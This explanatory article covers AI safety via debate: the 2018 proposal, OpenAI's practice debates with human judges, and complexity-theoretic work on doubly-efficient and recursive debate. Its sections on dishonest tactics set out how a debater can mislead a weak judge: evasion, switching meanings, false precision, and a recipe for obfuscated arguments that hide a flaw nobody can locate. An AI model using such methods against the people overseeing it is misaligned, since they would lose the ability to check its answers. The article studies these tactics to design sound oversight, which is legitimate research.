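# Obfuscated arguments and other built-in advantages for one side of a debate

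## How a judged debate is meant to favour the truth

In AI safety research, a debate is an exchange in which two debaters, who may be people or AI systems, defend opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually less able than they are, picks the winner. The aim is to help the judge reach correct answers to questions the judge could not settle alone. This works only if the debater with the correct answer has an advantage. The usual reason to expect one is that a debater defending a wrong answer must eventually say something false, which the opponent can expose. However, some advantages do not depend on being right. A debater may support a false conclusion with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate with reasonable effort. One position may also be easier to argue than the other, whatever its merits, and the rules may favour one speaker.

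### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from a limit of training by human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. People can often judge things they could not do themselves, such as a backflip performed by a robot, but an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken, so someone then has to criticise the criticism. A debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches something the judge can decide.

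The protocol is the set of rules on who may say what, in which order, and how the judge picks or scores the winner. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge names as winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information, so one side's win is the other's loss. In training, the AI model plays this game many times, typically against a copy of itself so that neither side is stronger, and is adjusted towards whatever wins. The statements after the opening answer are meant to make that answer trustworthy, so once training ends, developers need only the opening answer.

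Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter that could differ between settings. If this is true, debaters have an incentive to be honest. As *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains, when judges vote against any debater caught in a lie, and the best opponents can catch lies, the best strategy is never to lie. In the training game, neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. But experimenters usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest debater to defend an incorrect one, because they want to see whether the truth wins.

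The 2018 paper gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The choice now depends on how quickly a passport can be issued, which the judge can look up. The judge can ignore the beaches, prices and flight times, which nobody has mentioned, by assuming that a capable opponent would have raised the most damaging objection to Bali, so that if this one fails, the others would have failed too. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because they have conceded that Bali beat Alaska.

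Beth Barnes, who ran practice debates at OpenAI, pointed out on the podcast AXRP that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played well and raised the relevant criticisms.

Irving and colleagues also ran one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, while the debaters, two search programs, saw the whole image. One debater named the correct digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest debater could pick misleading ones. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest one no longer had to commit to one false digit in advance. The experiment shows that selective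 evidence can favour the truth under suitable rules, but the debaters did not reason in words and the judge was very unlike a person.

### Narrowing a dispute, and what the theory promises

The holiday debate narrowed through chance and the debaters' courtesy, whereas a recursive debate makes narrowing part of the protocol. A debater supports a large claim by splitting it into smaller subclaims. The debate then continues on just one disputed subclaim, and the splitting repeats until the judge can decide the remaining point directly.

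Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the counting of prime numbers. Suppose a debater says that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Asked to split the claim, the debater says that 97 of them are below 512 and 76 are above. Since the two figures must add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and here it is the second, which should be 75. The opponent points to it, the debater splits it again, and after ten halvings the dispute concerns a single number. The dishonest debater must now claim, for instance, that 1,001 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 11 × 13. The judge has only had to add a few pairs of figures and test one number, without counting the primes.

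Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems demand of a computer, gives a measure of how far this can reach. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that must finish in polynomial time: its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class known as P. If a single debater may hand over a solution for checking, the judge can settle those in the class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find and easy to verify. With two debaters and one statement from each, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

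∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads: there is a statement x such that, whatever reply y the opponent makes, the judge still decides for yes. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and, as far as anyone knows, enlarges the range of problems within reach. If the number of statements may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Working out who wins a board game with a limit on the number of turns is one example. A novice cannot tell which side ought to win a position in Go, but two perfect players can play it out and the novice can count the score.

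*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that whenever an efficient debate can settle a problem, the number of times the judge must consult the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states the two properties that theorists require of a debate protocol. Completeness means that a debater with a correct claim can win whatever the opponent does, and soundness means that a debater with an incorrect claim can be beaten. The 2018 game has both properties when the debaters play perfectly.

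The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In the prime example, the opponent had to know which half contained the false figure, and any laptop can work that out for numbers below 1,024. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the judge would still have only about 1,000 halvings to follow and one number to test. But the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^500 steps, more than any machine could complete, so an honest debater could not say which half was wrong.

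The 2018 paper presents its complexity results as analogies, with no expectation that practical systems will solve everything in PSPACE. Barnes, on AXRP, called unlimited computing power "a totally unreasonable assumption". Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also worry, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, that a winning strategy can exist without any training process being able to find it. They doubt that physical computers, however far beyond human ability, will solve the hardest cases even of NP problems. The theorem therefore shows that a weak judge need not be what limits debate, but it does not show whether truth wins between debaters with limited computing power. Theorists have since built models to answer that question.

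### Three ways one side can start ahead

Finding a flaw may take too much work, and so may explaining one that has been found. Suppose a company's accounts report a profit when it made a loss. The honest debater may know which entry is false but need two hours to explain the accounting rules that show why, when the judge has allowed ten minutes. Or both debaters may be sure, from long experience of similar firms, that the profit cannot be real, but neither can say which of the 20,000 entries is wrong.

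Narrowing helps a debater who can name the false entry, because that debater can steer each round towards it and the judge never has to hear about the other 19,999. It helps even when a full explanation would be extremely long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for the system to write out, which is the reason for wanting protocols that explore only part of it. But narrowing fails if nobody can locate the error. The honest debater then has to guess at each split which part contains it, and an entry picked at random is almost certain to be correct. The judge sees one correct entry and a debater who insists, based on experience the judge does not share, that something is wrong elsewhere. This is the obfuscated argument, and Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that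 people could often construct one on purpose.

An advantage can also come from the format. In the digit experiment with four pixels and no advance commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second, with the same pictures and the same judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger imbalance, which appeared when researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model by debate on mathematics problems. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Critics also began using bold type and capital letters. In a summary under the same title, two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton,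 attribute the advantage to the order of speaking, since the critic sees the solution and can adapt to it, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any criticism.

Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. Debate training then recovered about 45% of the gap in accuracy between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic with a real objection may not have room to explain it. A rule that corrects the format can thus bring back the problem of objections that need long explanations.

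This is the easiest of the three advantages to detect, since experimenters can swap the speaking order and compare results. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could make their statements simultaneously or hold a second debate with the order reversed, or that the judge could give the disadvantaged speaker a few extra points, as Go players do for whoever moves second.

Having the debaters swap places does not help when one position is easier to argue. The imbalance may come partly from the question. One example is enough to show that a warehouse contains a damaged box, but showing that it contains none requires checking every box. The judge is another source of imbalance. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if a dishonest debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The honest reply may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and people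 tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out will do better with debaters than without them, while a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias will do worse. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates these two kinds of judge, but do not know which side of it most people are on. They also do not know whether people judge calm, factual exchanges better than emotional ones, and think the reverse could be true. On moral issues, one side may be able to use a kind of argument that nearly everyone accepts, or the story of one named person, while the other has only a principle or a statistic.

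An answer may keep winning because it is true or because it is easy to defend, and experimenters cannot tell which from the verdicts alone. They can tell if they choose questions whose answers they already know. Irving and Askell put this first among their requirements for a useful test, although they eventually want to use debate for questions that have no other source of truth.

Questions about what to value have no answer key. People can examine and possibly revise their values, for example by hearing arguments on several sides, in a process called value reflection. The natural candidate for an answer key would be the view a person would reach with full knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. But nobody can look that view up, and Irving and Askell are unsure whether it is even well defined for actual people.

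## Practice debates between people: how the problem was found

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tested debate on people using physics questions, whose answers experimenters can know in advance, unlike the answers to questions about values. The debaters, who stood in for capable AI systems, knew some physics, while the judges knew little. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of this work, and Barnes and Christiano published an update in December 2020.

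The researchers chose human debaters because human experts and AI systems can have similar incentives. If a layperson hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist can earn as much from a lazy or wrong answer that looks good. An AI system that learns from a layperson's ratings has the same incentive. Rules that get honest answers from human experts might therefore work for AI systems too, and rules that fail with people would probably fail with more capable machines.

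### The questions and the judges

The team assigned an honest and a dishonest debater to each question. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer reliably, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single remark could settle. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because nobody could find a good explanation for what the toy does, though videos show it clearly. They did not expect debate to help someone whose only reason for an answer was having seen it happen.

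At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers read the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments, or had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, and the team then brought in more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

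Barnes and colleagues then gave up the statistical comparison and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They ran debates, looked for how the dishonest side avoided defeat, wrote a rule against each tactic and tried again. They later screened online judges with a short test. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, which excluded people who were inattentive or knew too much physics. Neither write-up reports the judges' accuracy.

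### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid answering questions. During one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if uneven freezing had made the ice's density vary. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. Barnes argued on AXRP that more careful reading would not have solved this. A listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to look into, though the physicists can.

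The team therefore replaced free text with a structured, recursive debate. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, supporting their answers with two to four subclaims in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to each other's subclaims. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Both sides had to present their own argument, so neither could set the terms of the discussion and leave the other to find flaws in it, as dishonest debaters had often done to their advantage in the free-text debates.

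The new format made another tactic more effective. A debater could offer subclaims that were all true but together suggested something false. Suppose someone argues that a company made a profit because its sales rose and its material costs fell, without mentioning that its wage bill doubled. An opponent who has to dispute one of the two subclaims will lose, since both are true. The team responded by adding a meta-debate to every round, about which answer the round's subclaims really supported. The honest debater could move the debate to that question.

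They also began asking judges to choose the better of two answers rather than decide whether a statement was true, because some statements, such as "the king of France is bald", are hard to call either true or false. Barnes noted on AXRP that this lets the judge's values affect the decision, since a debater can argue that an answer is better because choosing it will have good effects. Barnes recalled a similar argument from American policy debate, a competitive event for students, in which a team said that a verdict in its favour would benefit students by making policy debate more fun. Barnes was reluctant to forbid such appeals, because people will also want to use debate for questions about what they should do.

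Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does push aside more water once the air has gone, but the water would spill only if the ice and air together pushed aside more, which they don't. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the objection. The character limit left the honest debater too little room to explain the switch, and the judge could not penalise every ambiguous phrase, because honest debaters write them too.

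The remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the experimenters can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination also extends the questions that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long.

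Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may restart the debate from the point where the disputed term first came up, which requires both sides to act in good faith. Another brings in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. They had not tested the teammate version when they described it.

A dishonest debater could also stall. If chance decides who picks the next topic, they can return to the same question on every turn they get, so the debate never reaches a point that the judge can decide. Barnes worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless. Under a rule called recursion payments, a debater gives up a small part of their score each time they choose the topic. An honest debater who has seen a mistake can do this several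 times and win the points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses the points because there is no mistake to expose.

Debaters could win through false precision, so Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring. Suppose a subclaim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. If 98 out of 100 such claims are true, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points on the honest one from the true claims and loses about 10.6 on the two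 false ones.

Another rule let debaters make the probability of one subclaim depend on whether another was true. An honest debater may be sure that subclaims A and B cannot both be true without knowing which is false. The debater can express this by giving A a 50% chance, and B no chance if A is true. Giving each a separate 50% chance would not rule out both being true. With the dependent probabilities, the judge knows exactly what the debater knows, but still doesn't know where the error is.

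### An error that neither debater can locate

Barnes found the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. If no energy is lost to friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure, so its water should go further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

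A judge might well have accepted the perpetual motion argument as the simpler one, but Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this. They wanted judges to decide small claims, because comparing two large arguments gets harder as the subject becomes less familiar. Under their rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

By the end of 2020 they had a general description. According to Barnes and Christiano, a debater has an obfuscated argument when both sides know that its conclusion is false and the following conditions hold:

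- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a search without clues is unlikely to reach any of those steps.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too, and a dishonest opponent can then insist that there is an error somewhere without being able to say where. The honest debater can reply that an error would have been easy to find, so the opponent's failure to find one suggests there is none. Another condition for the tactic to work is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge of this. The reply may be untrue, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. They may also know it from long experience with similar problems, which they cannot pass on to the judge in a debate.

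The judge then has to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, though the two look almost the same. In both cases, one side presents a long argument and says that an error is unlikely, while the other says that an error is likely but cannot point to it. Every step the judge checks is correct in an honest argument, and almost every step is correct in an obfuscated one.

### How a chain of subclaims can hide the false one

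Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making obfuscated arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the opponent doesn't challenge it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports each point in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough unchallenged falsehoods to make the false answer easy to defend.

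A version in formal logic shows exactly what happens. Let F be a statement that both debaters know to be false, and let A be one that neither can decide and that seems equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater supports F with two subclaims:

(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right", and such a statement is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. If A is true, then (2) is false. If A is false, then (1) is false. Exactly one of the two subclaims is therefore wrong, and neither debater can tell which. To support (1), the dishonest debater takes another undecided statement, B:

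(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can split (2) in the same way with a third undecided statement. There are now four subclaims. One is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024. The honest debater is certain that F is false, but has to grant that each subclaim has a 99.9% chance of being true.

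The earlier rules do not help, because they rely on at least one debater knowing where the error is, and here neither does. Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes the meaning of a statement, but a dishonest debater who does not know where the error is can answer every question consistently. Recursion payments reward an honest debater who knows which part of the argument to examine, but one who has to guess will pay and usually find nothing.

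A debater can hide a false number in a similar way. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count things exactly over short ranges but can only estimate over long ones. Both know the true total for one long range. The dishonest debater states a total that is slightly too high, estimates each half of the range, and adds half of the discrepancy to each estimate so that the two figures add up to the stated total. The honest debater has only the same rough estimates for the halves and cannot say which one is wrong. With each split, the exaggeration in the disputed part gets smaller. If the estimates are fairly good, the dishonest debater's figure will probably be right by the time the range is short enough to count.

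### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Barnes and Christiano use it to show how both debaters can know that a claim is false without being able to find the false step. The question is whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. No public factorisation is known as of December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*

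The honest debater says that it does have such factors, because a standard test shows that the number is not prime. Such tests can show this without finding a factor. The honest debater adds a two-step proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and if it is true, the test never wrongly reports that a number has factors.

The dishonest debater says that there are none. A number that is not prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so it is enough to rule out factors in that range. The dishonest debater picks a number X within the range and argues:

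(1) No prime factor is smaller than X.

(2) No prime factor lies between X and the square root.

One of these must be false. The honest debater cannot always tell which, because about a thousand correct choices in a row would lead to the factor, and nobody knows how to find it. So the honest debater has to guess, and a wrong guess leads into a range that contains no factor, where everything the dishonest debater claims is true. (Barnes and Christiano do not stop at the square root. Without that limit, the honest debater could always name one false subclaim at the first split, because one of the two primes lies below the square root and the other above it.)

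The dishonest debater can also claim that one of the proof's steps is wrong but that they cannot say which, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. Checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, and the honest debater could probably explain this to the judge. Failing to find an error in the proof would then be good evidence that it has none, while failing to find a factor would mean very little. The example therefore meets the conditions about the argument itself but not the one about what the judge will believe. Barnes and Christiano needed examples from ordinary reasoning in which the two kinds of argument look alike.

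### Why spot checks do not help

When the debaters cannot direct the search, the judge can still check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check 20. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the error. To find it half the time, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

A recursive debate does even worse when the honest debater guesses which half to examine, because the debate ends at a single step. Each blind choice between two halves discards, on average, half of the remaining errors. If an argument has eight errors spread over 1,024 steps, ten blind choices reach an error less than 1% of the time.

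A judge with enough time to check all 1,000 steps would not need a complicated protocol. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters could then write out their arguments in full, and an AI model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them line by line.

Random checks work much better when a false conclusion requires many errors. With 10 wrong steps among the 1,000, a judge who checks 20 finds at least one about 18% of the time, and with 100 wrong steps about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong, but they believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

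### What the argument trees showed

To see whether ordinary physics debates have this problem, Barnes and Christiano drew arguments as trees, with the main question at the top and each claim below it split into the subclaims that support it. They made dishonest trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, they could not tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy alternative to going through every subclaim. As far as they could tell, someone could build a tree like this for every physics question they had been studying.

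Barnes and Christiano also drew two partial trees for correct answers. One had around 30 subclaims when it was less than half complete. At the ends of its branches, where the judge would have to decide, the debaters hardly disagreed. In the largest disagreement, one side gave a subclaim a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. The judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

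The bar is so high because of the scoring rule. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the logarithmic score favours the honest debater only when the judge's own probability is above about 98.9%. A judge who knows little physics and thinks a true subclaim is "almost certainly" right, at 97%, would prefer the dishonest figure. The dishonest debater can therefore express a small doubt about each of many true subclaims, and the judge will find every doubt reasonable.

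The other tree, for a question about three icebergs, had more than 20 subclaims, and only one of its branches had reached a point that a judge could decide. Its author thought the honest debater would probably lose if the debate ended at one particular subclaim, and that this part needed restructuring to cover all the forces on the iceberg. A better debater might therefore have found a shorter or clearer honest argument. The trees are two reasonable attempts, and the best possible honest argument may be much easier to judge.

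The evidence about the dishonest trees is also thin. Barnes said on AXRP in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can make such arguments. The team had invented a number of them and judged from these that a person could become good at it with practice. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that this had not been done systematically. So the people who judged the flaws hard to find were largely those who had put them there, and a physicist new to the argument might have spotted them quickly.

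The write-ups do not compare the accuracy of judges who faced obfuscated arguments with that of judges who did not, so they do not show how often such an argument wins or how much practice it takes to write one. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that obfuscated arguments add much in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater there can already be vague or change the subject. People may also be a poor guide to what AI systems can do, since a model might be much better than a person at constructing such arguments. The question was still open in 2026, when *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* included obfuscated arguments among the issues that a full safety case for debate must address and that its own experiment does not fully test.

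### Whether judges could ban such arguments

If obfuscated arguments look odd, a rule could forbid them. Barnes suggested on AXRP that monitors could watch debates for suspicious styles of argument and the debaters could argue about whether a tactic was fair. Such a rule would probably work in the RSA-2048 example, because an argument that can be refuted only by factoring a huge number is easy to recognise.

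Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones and did not find one. A dishonest debater's argument is not the reason they hold their belief, but the same is often true of an honest expert. The expert may have reached the answer by a shortcut learned over years of practice, and then has to build a longer argument for a judge who does not trust the shortcut. Dishonest arguments are also long and depend on every step being right, but the honest trees had the same weakness, since one wrong subclaim among dozens could invalidate the whole argument. A ban on long, fragile arguments would therefore stop honest debaters from defending some correct answers. Mathematicians, too, have believed some incorrect proofs for years, although nobody wrote them to deceive.

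One reader proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could win it. An experienced physicist may feel that the opponent's approach makes a problem needlessly messy but have no argument for this beyond having solved many such problems. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of mechanics, where an argument about forces can look suspicious to someone who knows that an argument about energy is usually simpler. Barnes did not know quantum physics, so nothing would have looked suspicious there. Most judges are in that position on most subjects, and the dishonest debater has to fool only the judge.

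This reply is convincing for subjects in which honest explanations are long, but it is based on two honest trees, both unfinished. Where experts can usually give a short explanation, a limit on length might exclude many obfuscated arguments while excluding few honest ones. The team did not measure how often experts can explain their answers briefly.

Another reader suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge can follow, then quote from each other's text. The honest debater could point to any statement that lacked support. The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step and be 90%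 sure of as a result.

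## Proofs about cost: why narrowing down a dispute can fail

The practice debates suggested that an honest debater might have to search a whole argument for its one flaw. They could not show how much work that takes, or whether better rules would reduce it. Complexity theory can answer such questions once someone defines what counts as work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) did this for debaters with limited computing power. Under its protocol, the honest side can always win within its computing limits, provided that the debaters can write out the full argument. In attempts to drop that condition, obfuscated arguments became a problem again.

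### Counting human judgments

The 2018 theory used a program in place of the judge. Nobody can write down a person's judgment as a program, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a human-judgment oracle, which answers any simple yes-or-no question as a human judge would. Each question counts as one step. A task is then a set of written instructions, some of which require asking the oracle a question. One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The reviewer must search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks and measured final exam results, and combine the findings statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment, so the reviewer has to ask the oracle about each study.

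The debaters and the judge can all consult the oracle, but only the judge's questions count as human labour, because a real person has to answer them. A debater's query represents an AI system predicting what a person would say. The model therefore assumes that debaters predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

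The oracle is also a black box, which means that everyone can see its answers but not how it reaches them. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment this way. This assumption explains why the theory needs two debaters. A well-known theorem says that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the proof rewrites the whole computation as algebra, which nobody can do with a person's judgment, and the theorem is false for some black boxes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, a checker who faces a single AI system has to verify them all, whereas an opponent can tell the checker which one to look at.

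### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate has three steps:

1. One debater writes out the whole argument, with a predicted human answer wherever the instructions call for a judgment.
2. The other debater points to one step and says that it is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, which takes at most one question to a person. If the step is right, the first debater wins, and otherwise the second does.

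In an argument with T steps, the honest debater needs computing work proportional to T log T to win, whichever side it is on and even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For a million steps, that is roughly 20 times the work of carrying out the task once. The judge asks a fixed number of questions however large T is. Irving and colleagues had left whether lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question. In this model, the rules make lying harder, because an honest opponent can redo all T steps and compare the results.

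*Debate is efficient with your time* counts how much the judge has to read when the task is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose stated output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its stated output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, although the first debater has to write a million bits.

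The protocol's practical appeal is clearest for long documents. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, so a developer who trains an AI system to draft contracts needs every passage to be right. Having lawyers read a whole contract for each piece of training feedback would be far too expensive, but under this protocol they read only the disputed passage. After training, the debate runs without people, and users trust the first debater's output as long as the second finds no fault with it.

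People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judgments that vary. In the caffeine review, the first debater might say that a person would call a certain study flawed with probability 3/4. If the opponent disputes this, a group of raters judges the study, and the first debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4. Small errors can still add up, and a debater who is wrong by one part in a thousand on each of a thousand judgments may change the outcome completely. The theorem therefore requires that if the probabilities of the individual judgments shift slightly, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K times as much.

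The number of human answers then grows with the square of K, so for a task of a million steps, the protocol saves labour only if K is well below 1,000. The honest debater's advantage is also modest. The first debater wins at least 60% of the time with a true claim and at most 40% with a false one, though repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. A fixed number of questions can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million human answers even when K is 1. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so this figure is not an estimate for a real debate, but the theorem alone does not show that the number of answers would be practical.

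The larger drawback is that someone has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a debater who wrote a program would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate therefore has the same length limit as the written-out arguments that a reader suggested to Barnes and Christiano.

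*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, points out that the limit can matter even if a version of an AI system's reasoning that people can check is only polynomially longer than the original, because polynomials can be enormous. Such a version should exist, since the system's reasoning and a person's judgment are both computations and, according to a widely held thesis, any physical computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. But if the length of the human version is the hundredth power of the original's, ten steps of AI reasoning become 10^100. This could happen when a language model has learned a shortcut from its training data. The model applies the shortcut in moments, but a justification from first principles might be as long as the data.

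### Why recursion saves so much work, and how it fails

Recursive debate was supposed to solve this by expanding only the part in dispute. To study recursive debate, the 2024 post adds a second oracle, which represents what the AI debaters know. It can answer every question a human judge can, and some others, but it may also answer "I don't know". Any question it can answer breaks down into a longer series of steps that people can check.

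Suppose the AI system's own argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a human can check. Writing everything out takes 1,000,000 steps. With recursion, the first debater writes only the original 1,000 steps, and the opponent disputes one of them. The first debater expands that step into 1,000 more, the opponent disputes one of these, and the judge checks it, so the first debater has written 2,000 steps in total. With five levels, the first debater writes 5,000 steps instead of 10^15.

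The saving depends on the opponent knowing which step to dispute. If the honest answer to all 1,000 questions is "I don't know", a dishonest debater can still give definite answers, with just one wrong. The opponent cannot tell which one, and would have to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding it, which brings the total back to a million.

Such an argument is easy to construct with prime factors. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges of ten and claim that no range contains a factor. The claims about 81 to 90 and 91 to 100 are false, and a laptop could find this out immediately. For a 600-digit product of two large random primes, the dishonest debater can make the same claims about 1,000 ranges with no more effort. As with RSA-2048, both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but the opponent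 cannot say which without finding a range that contains a factor. At most two of the claims are false, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 500 chance of finding one.

In the formal model, this example shows that naive recursion does not guarantee that an honest debater can win. If factoring is as hard as people believe, skill will not help the honest debater, because refuting the lie takes an infeasible amount of computation, while telling it takes very little. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem because the dishonest debater would have to write out the check of every possible factor, which no computer could finish for a 600-digit number.

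Splitting an argument is harmless in other cases. The 2023 paper includes a working protocol that repeatedly halves a computation. The first debater states what the computer's memory should contain at the halfway point, the opponent chooses which half to dispute, and they continue until a single step remains. An honest opponent always chooses correctly because it has run the whole computation and recorded the memory's contents. In the factoring case, however, the smaller questions are harder than the original. It is easy to determine whether the number is prime, but not whether it has a factor in a given range.

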